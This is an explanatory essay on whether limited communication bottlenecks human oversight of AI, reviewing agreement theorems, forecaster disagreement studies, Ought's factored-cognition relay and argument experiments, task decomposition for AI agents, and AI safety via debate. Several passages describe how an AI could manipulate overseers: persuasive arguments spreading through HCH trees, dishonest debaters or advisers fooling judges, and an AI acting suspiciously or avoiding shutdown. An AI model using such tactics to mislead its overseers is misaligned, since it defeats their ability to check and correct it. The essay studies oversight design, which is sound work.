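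An efficient method can require a conversation whose length grows exponentially with *c*, the number of bits in the ideal conversation. A proof shows that efficiently reaching perfect decisions sometimes takes about $2^{c-2}$ bits, unless P = NP, which would mean that every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. An ideal conversation of 10 bits could become one of about 256 bits, and one of 30 bits could become one of about 268 million.

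They also show that agreement can be a poor guide to reward. In some of their games, Alice and Bob agree immediately on the best action but earn at most $2^{-c/2}$, on a scale where the highest reward is 1. If *c* is 10, that is about 0.03. If they continue until further exchanges would never change their agreement, they are sure to earn at least $2^{-c/2}$, which is still very little. Even reaching that point can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. With 1,000 possible observations, they might need on the order of 1,000 rounds, although either could have reported everything they saw in 10 bits.

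Bedaywi and colleagues prove that a short, useful conversation exists whenever people's pieces of information are substitutes in Frongillo and colleagues' sense. So in the cases where people can safely rely on agreement, they also don't need to say much.

This gives some support to the idea that choosing what to say is harder than saying it, as with the missing items in hospital handovers. But the method needs a complete list of what each person might observe and how good each action would then be. Overseers of a new AI system don't have that list, and if they did, they would already know which combinations of clues to look for.

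### Many people, many objectives and different priors

Real overseers don't share a prior, and they usually have to agree about more than one thing. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends Aaronson's approach to this case. A group of *N* agents, some human and some AI, has to agree on *M* objectives, such as how helpful, honest or harmless a given behaviour is. For every objective, all their estimates have to lie within *ε* of each other with probability greater than 1 − *δ*. In the hardest cases, the number of bits they must exchange is at least on the order of

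$$M\,N^2\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The Ω in front of the formula means that the true number is at least some fixed multiple of the formula's value. The agents are honest, reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and no message gets lost. Nayebi argues that if even these agents need a lot of communication to agree, real people and AI systems will need at least as much. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi concluded that, in practice, people should avoid anything that is already inefficient in this ideal setting.

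For small groups, the bound is low. If the fixed multiple is 1, ten agents agreeing on five objectives to within 0.01 need at least 3,300 bits, or five and a half minutes at 10 bits per second. Fifty agents with a thousand objectives need at least 16.6 million bits, or about 460 hours. Nayebi concludes that nobody can efficiently align AI with "all human values", and that people should settle on a few objectives.

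The *N*² formula may overstate how much some groups need to communicate. An earlier version of the proof, in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, adds up what each pair must exchange, but groups can often avoid communicating in pairs. Suppose each of 50 people holds a private number and the group needs the average to within about 0.01. If everyone sends their number to a chair, who sends back the average, they need roughly 660 bits in total, while the formula gives 16,600. The formula therefore seems to describe groups in which everyone deals separately with everyone else, rather than every committee. Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, treats the number of objectives as the more fundamental problem. It points out that *N*² falls to *N* if the AI systems have to agree only with people and not with each other.

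Different priors can be much more expensive. Nayebi's method for reaching agreement has two stages. The agents first exchange messages until a single shared prior could account for everything they now believe. From then on they proceed much as Aaronson's Bayesians do. For a broad class of such methods, in which no single bit changes anyone's mind too abruptly, the bound rises to the order of

$$M\,N^2\left(D\,\nu + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

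*D* is the number of situations the agents have to tell apart, and *ν* measures how much their priors differ. If 30 yes-or-no facts about an AI system matter, *D* is 2³⁰, or about a billion. Two people whose priors differ by 0.1 would then need about 430 million bits to agree on one objective, which would take about 500 days of nonstop talking.

This is the best theoretical support for the bottleneck claim, because it shows that without a common prior, the conversation can grow with the number of possibilities, *D*. Aaronson's most striking conclusion, that the conversation's length need not depend on *D*, therefore doesn't carry over to this case. However, the lower bound for all possible methods does not include *D*, so a better method might avoid this growth.

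Both bounds describe the worst case, so an average group may need fewer bits. They also don't establish whether the agents reach the right answer, or whether they need to agree at all. A committee can approve or stop a model by majority vote while its members hold very different estimates. The theory gives no reason to think that disagreement alone would make them decide badly.

### Forecasters who did not converge

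Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when well-informed people have plenty of time to change each other's minds. In the first, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 were experts on the risks or related subjects.

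Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts.

The participants exchanged millions of words, but their views hardly converged. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

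Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed this up with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project over eight weeks in 2023.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
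|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Its estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Lack of time doesn't explain the disagreement well. If people accept a difference of ten percentage points and a 10% chance of ending up further apart than that, Aaronson's limit is 1,000 announcements. At a minute each, these would take about 17 hours, and every participant spent longer than that. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

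The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty, so most of the disagreement was not about the next few years.

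The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how fast the world changes. The sceptics gave more weight to the slow pace of most past change and wanted stronger evidence before expecting faster change.

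That looks very much like a difference in priors, which fits Aaronson's conclusion. He had expected to find that people disagree because reaching agreement takes long conversations or hard calculations, but he concluded that they disagree because their priors differ. In his view, Alice can work out what she would believe if she had Bob's prior, but this gives her no reason to adopt that prior.

The participants could already explain the other side's view. If they understood it and still rejected it, sending them more of it would probably have achieved little. This counts against the bottleneck claim, although a defender could reasonably reply, given Nayebi's second bound, that a prior built up over decades contains too much information to pass on in a hundred hours.

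Both studies have limits as evidence about oversight. The researchers chose the second group because its members disagreed, and the question was about a unique event decades away, so they could not check the answer, while two reviewers who disagree about whether an agent used a stolen password can check the log.

Small risks require a stricter standard of agreement. In the first row of the earlier table, estimates within 25 points of each other count as agreement, and the concerned and sceptical groups met that standard before they began talking. To tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, overseers need a standard of less than one point, which raises the limit on the conversation to hundreds of hours. Frongillo and colleagues note that estimates of one in a hundred and one in ten billion are close by squared distance but mean very different things to someone planning for a disaster. They prove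 that with a measure that reflects such ratios, people can still reach agreement in a number of bits that does not depend on what they know.

The forecasters also show that people can agree and be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's 2025 follow-up. Both groups thought it very unlikely, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

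## Splitting a question among people who each see a small part

The forecasters in these studies could read everything the other side had to say. In amplification, each person gets only a small part of a question and a few minutes to answer it, and may never learn what the whole question was. If groups could solve hard problems this way, overseers would need to tell each other very little, and the strong form of the bottleneck claim would be hard to defend.

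### A tree of copies

The non-profit research group Ought spent several years testing the limits of this approach. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer immediately. With their help, you can answer many questions that you couldn't answer alone.

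If every copy can also consult copies of its own, without end, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In 2016 Christiano described it as the best way he knew to precisely define a person's "enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems.

Suppose Ana has to find out whether an agent used a stolen password, and the only evidence is the 1,000-page log. At 238 words a minute, she could read fewer than five pages in her 15 minutes. So she passes on a link to the log without opening it.

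1. Ana asks one copy of herself to list every password the agent copies or saves, and another to list every password it uses to log in.
2. Neither copy can read 1,000 pages, so each of them calls on 100 more copies and gives them ten pages each.
3. Ten pages are still too many, so each of those copies divides them among three others, who read three or four pages and report what they find. Usually they find nothing.
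4. The answers travel back up, and the two copies Ana first asked each turn 100 short answers into a list.
5. Ana gives both lists to a fresh copy, who looks for a password that is on both.
6. That copy finds one, copied on page 150 and used on page 830, and Ana answers yes.

Nobody reads more than four pages of the log, and the readers don't need to know that anyone suspects a break-in. The tree has 804 people, including Ana. If they all take their full 15 minutes, they work a total of 201 hours, nearly four times as long as one person would need to read the log.

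The tree finds the break-in only because Ana asked about passwords and logins. If she had asked the readers to report anything dangerous, they would have passed over both entries. Choosing the subquestions is now the hard part. Ana can delegate some of that too, by first asking a copy how agents break into servers and what traces they leave. Ought's researchers considered this kind of question especially important because they didn't expect people to divide hard problems well using only their own first ideas.

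In iterated amplification, an AI system trained on the combined answers replaces the copies in the next round, so nobody plans to hire 804 people or an endless tree of them. Short tasks suit this method because developers can record many people working for ten minutes but hardly anyone working on one problem for ten years.

### How much each overseer may see

William Saunders, who later worked on Ought's experiments, pointed out that people were discussing two different versions of this plan. A high-bandwidth overseer, like Ana or one of her copies, has between 15 minutes and a day to look at as much of the material as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer can respond only to inputs from a limited set, and the answers to their subquestions must also come from that set. They can pass on larger things, such as a log, without looking at them.

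Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. In bits, that is

$$\log_2 10^8 \approx 27 \qquad\qquad \log_2 10^{30} \approx 100$$

Saunders calculated that these limits allow between two and seven words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, or between 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, which is more predictable. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need about three seconds at the lower limit and ten at the upper.

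Christiano was worried about manipulation. *Universality and Security Amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Asking ten copies of a person instead of one protects against random lapses, because the copies will rarely lapse together. But an argument that persuades one copy will persuade all ten, so their errors under attack are correlated and the extra copies don't help.

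A wide channel also lets an attack spread, since a copy who falls for an argument can repeat it to others. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a critic of HCH, describes how this could happen without any attacker. In an enormous tree, some copies will stray from their task and send up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. The copies above them pass on the messages they find most convincing, so those that reach the top have been selected from a vast number for being convincing, whether or not they are true.

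Short messages leave less room for such arguments, and people can test many of these messages in advance. Christiano imagined ten people each trying a random query every 30 seconds for a year, or about two million queries in total. He expected people deliberately looking for attacks to find them ten to a thousand times as often as random trying would, so a year's work could match 100 million (10⁸) random queries. At that rate, the team would need 10²² years to cover 10³⁰ queries.

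Both numbers are guesses, and Christiano did not know where between them attacks would begin to appear. His measure also reflects how rare a query is rather than how long it is. A 27-bit query would come up about once in 10⁸ random draws, so a long but ordinary question could count as simpler than a short, strange one.

He hoped that dividing a question would make its parts simpler in this sense. For example, "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. The person who answers it can't tell which, so an argument hidden in the original question probably hasn't reached them.

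Splitting a question this way keeps people from using skills they have but can't explain. Someone who has learned French from examples can translate a sentence by looking at it, but can't divide that ability into steps for others to carry out. If no translator may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds, the overseers might not know French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He still hoped that enough of them together could reason about anything, and find a safe way to use outside experts for the rest.

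Saunders was less confident. If there are only 10⁸ possible inputs, developers could write down a person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. So anyone who doubts that a large number of such tables could do a job should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. In his view, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and an AI trained this way would learn that explicit method rather than learning to reason directly from people.

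This complicates the bottleneck claim. A wider channel between honest colleagues wastes time at worst, but it could make the decision worse if some of the information comes from an AI system that steers toward a particular outcome.

### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ought had people solve problems in a chain, an idea from Buck Shlegeris. The 103 volunteers were programmers, and the problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes.

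Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The chain ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

Players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, on each problem. One programmer taking 90 minutes per problem would have solved 32 in the same time.

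Ought's researchers warned against concluding from these poor results that the relay is much less efficient than ordinary work, because they had no comparison group of people solving the same problems alone. They did think the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might improve with practice. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players, so many of the problems received little work. One answer counted as a failure was off by 0.00000001.

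Players spent much of their time catching up. A person can read about 2,400 words in ten minutes, and one player described opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, that player spent the whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole problem. Other players began marking their notes to show their successors what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

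In one successful case, players quickly built on each other's work. But a participant told Wentworth that more often somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If so, some of the few successes are weak evidence of whether dividing the work helps.

Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long in a relay as it would take him alone. He thought that even a copy of himself who knew the answer would find it hard to explain the solution to a copy who didn't.

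The longest chain had 41 players. A mistake in one line of its code was still there when the last player finished, and probably contributed to the failure. There is no sign that anyone noticed the mistake, so the chain does not appear to have lost a warning. To find it, a player had to read and understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. The relay created much of this time shortage, because one person with the same 410 minutes would have had to learn the problem only once.

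### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment closer to HCH than the relay, whose players worked in a chain and could see the whole problem. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the case. Judges who had not read the review each looked at a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold.

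The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. They analysed 49 arguments and collected 2,722 judgements on them. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges checked whether the quotations supported the smaller claims, and others checked whether the smaller claims supported the main one.

| | Share of accepted claims that were true (precision) | Share of true claims accepted (recall) | Share of all verdicts that were right (accuracy) |
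|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 10 true claims and 1 false claim, and rejected 14 true claims. A committee that approved AI systems this way would seldom approve a bad one, but would reject more than half of the good ones.

These figures overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the settings for each depth after seeing the results. The settings determine how much weight the most sceptical judges get and how high an estimate has to be for a step to pass. Choosing them afterwards gave an accuracy of 55% even at depth 0, where judges could do no better than guess. Two other settings at depth 2 gave 55% and 59%. The best one came close to giving every judge a veto, since one estimate below 23% for any step, out of about 32 judgements on each argument, was practically enough to make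 a claim fail.

The gap between depth 1 and depth 2 is too small to show that the extra level helped. Ought's staff also wrote both the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that would suit depth 2. The experiment does support the modest conclusion that people who see isolated steps can catch some bad arguments.

One of the errors clearly shows how information was lost. The claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Judges saw that the reviewer had called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and mentioned "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college, but the clues to their age were spread across the review. The second expert had read all of these clues but could quote only 200 characters to convey them.

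Somebody knew the decisive fact, but the judges didn't get it. A higher character limit would have helped, but so would different rules. "One of them is a college graduate" takes 33 characters, but the second expert wasn't allowed to write it because rebuttals had to be quotations. The channel was already much too wide by Christiano's standard. A judge could see 200 characters for a claim and 200 against it, which at one bit per character is four times the amount he considered probably unsafe.

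Other errors came from poor judgement. One reviewer was excited that a film was spreading despite a ban in China. Judges accepted the claim that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement was spreading, when the reviewer was praising its artistic treatment of history. The evidence didn't mention gladness about the politics, and the judges could have noticed this gap without reading more. Ought found that overlooked gaps like this contributed to eight of the nine cases in which judges accepted a false claim under one of the settings.

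### Why divided work goes wrong

Wentworth had expected the relay to fail and considers HCH hopeless. He argues that people are bad at finding ways to divide a problem unless someone has already found one, so good divisions are scarce. He also thinks that large organisations fail mainly because information doesn't get through. Most people he has met in bureaucracies were trying to help. He has also worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone sought undeserved credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

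One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. A business owner knows what the contract is for, and a lawyer knows the law. Both want it to be good, but he expects an owner who also knew the law would usually write a much better one. An engineer who replied to him had seen something similar on successful teams of ten, where everyone constantly explained things to everyone else until they all understood much of each other's work. The engineer was sure that 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

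Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, thinks Wentworth is too quick to apply this to HCH. Economic explanations of why organisations are inefficient nearly always assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in these theories would disappear. The copies in HCH all want the same thing and their labour is free, so they may not have the problems of a real company. Wei Dai is sceptical of HCH himself, but he wants to know why shared goals and unlimited labour would not be enough.

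An anecdote from the same discussion gives part of an answer. Early in the pandemic, a group of housemates spent hours every week negotiating who could do what. They wished each other well and trusted each other to be honest, but the talks exhausted everyone. They then agreed that people could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Most of the negotiation stopped, because with a price they no longer had to work out what an evening with friends was worth to someone else.

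Joe Collman accepts most of what Wentworth says about bureaucracies, but thinks it mainly shows that HCH would be wasteful, which doesn't matter with unlimited copies. The person at the top could send the question unchanged to many teams, have other teams criticise their answers, and put more than 99% of the effort into checking. No real organisation has the resources to do that, and Collman concedes that an AI system trained to approximate HCH might not either.

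Wentworth answers that checking can't reveal a question nobody thought to ask. If neither Ana nor any of her copies thinks of passwords, the tree will produce a confident answer that all is well. Collman would choose the people at the top very carefully and is "pretty confident" that a good team would think of what matters. This is a weak guarantee, but he doubts that any plan relying on human judgement can offer a better one.

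Ought's experiments count against the hope that shared goals are enough. The relay players had no reason to work against each other, but they solved only four of 40 problems. Wei Dai could fairly reply that ten minutes per player is far from unlimited labour. The experiments also don't test his explanation of why companies and governments fail, because the players had no budgets or promotions to compete for.

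The relay fits well with Wentworth's point that good ways to divide a problem are scarce. Players made progress when a predecessor had found a self-contained next step, and struggled when nobody had. His point about information explains the activists but not the bug, which nobody knew about. Neither experiment shows that good ways to divide a problem remain scarce once people have practised finding them.

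Collman's remedy works only if people make different mistakes. If the bug was there from the start, and each of the 41 players had an independent 10% chance of spotting it, there was a 99% chance that at least one would. Either their chances were far lower, or the same obstacle stopped them all. More judges wouldn't have helped with the argument about the activists either, because they would all have seen the same misleading quotations. Under Collman's proposal, which neither experiment tried, several teams would have started afresh from the original problem or the full review.

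### Smaller steps for AI agents

AI agents make it easy to test redundancy on a scale that would be impossible with volunteers. They also resemble Christiano's copies more closely than any group of people does, because developers can run the same model thousands of times.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and every one has to be right. For each move, their system showed the current position to an AI model and asked for the next move, repeating the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right move wins with probability

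$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would make a mistake about once every 100 moves. If each move required a four-vote lead, the model would have about a 99% chance of completing all the moves without a mistake. The real system made no mistakes.

This strongly supports Collman, but only for tasks that someone has already divided well. Meyerson and colleagues told the system in advance what counted as a step. Voting also backfires if the model is usually wrong. When *p* is 40%, requiring a four-vote lead gives the right move only about a one-in-six chance of winning.

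*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found similar steps in another puzzle, where two blocks of pieces must swap places on a narrow board. The models handled most moves almost perfectly but got a few of them wrong more than half the time. With 13 pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the puzzle when working one move at a time, even with voting.

Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by letting the model see a little more. When its answers to a step differed, they had it work out the next eight moves instead of one, starting from neighbouring positions as well as the current one. A bad move then often led to a contradiction that the model could detect. With this change, o4-mini solved the same puzzle in 76% of attempts. A similar change, such as giving one player an hour, may have helped the 41 programmers more than adding another player with ten minutes.

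Different models also made errors on different moves, so a mixed group could outvote mistakes that copies of one model would all make. Human overseers have this advantage because they differ from one another far more than Christiano's copies do.

Dividing work too finely can move the errors to the point where the parts are combined, as *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* illustrates.

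This pilot study from August 2026 had AI agents calculate the value-added tax on transactions and compared a single agent with teams that divided the task more and more finely.

| How finely the agents divided the work | Wrong answers | First error before the final step | First error at the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 49 | 30 | 19 |
| Coarsely | 56 | 23 | 33 |
| Intermediate, first version | 34 | 15 | 19 |
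| Intermediate, second version | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| Most finely | 46 | 7 | 39 |

The single agent usually went wrong early, when deciding which country's rules applied. Dividing the work most finely removed most of those early errors but doubled the errors at the final step, where one agent with a very narrow task had to reconcile the others' results. Whether communication is the bottleneck can therefore depend on how a manager divides the work. Better communication would not have helped the single agent, but it might have helped the most divided team if its last agent was missing facts. The error counts can't show whether that agent lacked facts or had them all and misjudged them.

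Tax questions at least have steps with right answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some parts of a hard safety question will remain judgement calls on which experts disagree. Someone may have to decide, for example, how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming. Dividing the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

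In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) divided questions between people and an AI model. For each question on which the model had little confidence, it wrote about nine subtasks, answered them, and gave people the ones on which its confidence was lowest. The model then combined all the answers. The whole study recruited more than 420 people.

Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required searching for facts, by 25 on questions about long texts, and by 18 on a very hard academic exam. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These numbers are uncertain because the test covered only 122 questions from eight collections. People also contributed little to the gain on long texts, since they received only 0.5% of those subtasks.

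The method brought no improvement on the three collections that tested whether people could detect deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be acting suspiciously while advising someone about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about gardening and gave nobody the question of whether the AI was acting suspiciously. Even if the participants had answered every subtask perfectly and sent back their answers without any loss, the group would not have answered that question.

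Xu and colleagues suggest having the model divide such tasks in a way that preserves their purpose. A simple way would be to show everyone the original question, which a person could read in a few seconds. But a low-bandwidth overseer has room for only about ten words of ordinary English, so the question could use up the entire channel.

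## Letting a judge decide from a short debate

In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI model turned a question about suspicious behaviour into subtasks about gardening, and nobody in the group had a reason to object. Debate adds an opponent who has one, and the judge only has to follow the part the two sides dispute.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a debate over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob says Bali is better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice. If there were ten sensible options for each statement, a debate of six statements could go a million ways, and the judge would read only one.

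The one path a debate takes is good evidence about the others if both debaters are skilled, because each would have taken a better path if one existed. Similarly, an amateur who watches a single game between two professional Go players can get a fair idea of which is stronger. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

Suppose an agent has deleted files on 1,024 servers. Alice says it deleted 5,000 files, but the true number is 5,040. The judge has no time to add up 1,024 numbers. So Alice has to give a total for each half of the servers, Bob says which total is wrong, and they repeat this with that half.

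| Rounds so far | Servers in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 5,000 | 5,040 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 2,500 | 2,540 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 1,260 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 641 to 768 | 610 | 650 |
| 10 | 700 | 2 | 42 |

If Alice's total is wrong and her two halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too, so splitting the total can't remove the error. After ten rounds they disagree about a single server. The judge has checked ten additions and now looks up one number. A million servers would take only 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers, where the last step is to check whether one number is prime.

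The judge must be able to check the last step, which here means opening the records of server 700 and trusting them. Alice must commit to both subtotals before Bob chooses, or she could move the missing 40 files to the other half. Bob must be able to find the wrong half, which he can do only by adding up the numbers himself, so debate saves the judge's time by using the debaters' time.

Likewise, debate gives somebody a motive to search the 1,000-page log for the two pages that reveal the break-in, but it doesn't make those pages easier to find.

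Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the computation has *s* simple logical steps, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits: the location of the step, Alice's result for it, and its two inputs. For a million steps that is about 23 bits, or a little over two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. It is even less than the 27 bits that Christiano thought probably safe for a low-bandwidth overseer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

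The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is perfectly accurate on the one step that matters. If people met these conditions, communication with the judge would almost never be the bottleneck. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to use human judgement sparingly, and treats it as an oracle that answers one question at a time. But real judges make mistakes and have opinions of their own.

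### A judge who sees six pixels

The first experiment, run by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used no people. Two AI players saw a full image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a simple image classifier.

With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the rates were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison is a little uneven. The judge of a debate chose between two digits instead of ten, though the liar could try all nine wrong digits.

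The honest player won less often when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, winning 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The rules also excluded some useful evidence. Players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and colleagues think this is probably why the judge so often mistook a 5 for an 8. The judge might have done better with more pixels, but seeing a single blank pixel would also have helped.

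### Judges who have not read the story

Most experiments with human judges use QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has read little or none of it.

Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story, enough to read about 360 words. Some also saw quotations that writers had picked to support a right and a wrong answer, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

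The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per decision. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a much better result by not letting the judge read the story at all. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that software had checked against the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

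They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer picked at random. The adviser is therefore wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Twenty-one people judged three-round debates of at most 900 words. A single adviser had the same 900-word limit.

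| Study | Neither debate nor adviser | Single adviser | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 75% | not tested | 72% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments could look at the story, so the debaters had less to tell them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attributed their better result to this difference, to longer debates and to letting the judge ask questions. The last explanation is doubtful, because Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether or not judges could question the debaters.

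### What the narrow channel costs

The gap between judges' accuracy after a debate and the estimated accuracy with the full text is a rough measure of what judges lose by not reading the story. It was 8.5 percentage points for Michael and colleagues. For Khan and colleagues, it was one point using their own minimum estimate of 89% for full-text accuracy, or 4.5 points using the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated for similar questions. Neither team had its own judges read the stories. The 89% comes from readers in an earlier study, and the 92.5% comes from the debaters' opinions of whether the official answers were right.

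A 5,000-word story takes about 21 minutes to read, and 900 words of debate take less than four. Losing a few points of accuracy to save more than four fifths of the reading time seems worthwhile, at least for the judge.

Some of that loss comes from deception rather than the narrow channel, because half the words in a debate come from someone trying to mislead the judge. The results with human advisers help separate the two causes. Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, and judges were right in 74% of all consultancies. If there were equal numbers of honest and dishonest advisers, judges must have been right in roughly 88% of consultancies with an honest one. So a short account from one honest person who had read the story brought judges within about five points of the accuracy achieved with the full text, even though they had no way of knowing that the person was honest.

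This is some of the most direct evidence on the bottleneck claim, since one person tells another about a text that only the first has read. It counts against the strong form of the claim, because dishonesty hurt judges far more than brevity did, and dishonest advisers had just as many words as honest ones.

More words didn't make up for the lack of an opponent, either. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultancies averaged four rounds and revealed 5.8% of the story, while debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5%, yet the debate judges were right more often. An adviser's unsupported claim is weak evidence on its own, but it is stronger, even without a quotation, when an opponent has had every chance to refute it and hasn't.

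An important difference from oversight is that these judges had one question and two possible answers before anyone spoke. Someone briefing a committee on a log often doesn't know what the question is, and has to leave things out without knowing what matters.

Khan and colleagues also went through every debate in which a judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the matter. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. In 26%, the right answer was hard to show with quotations at all, which looks most like a real limit of the channel. (Some debates had several of these problems.)

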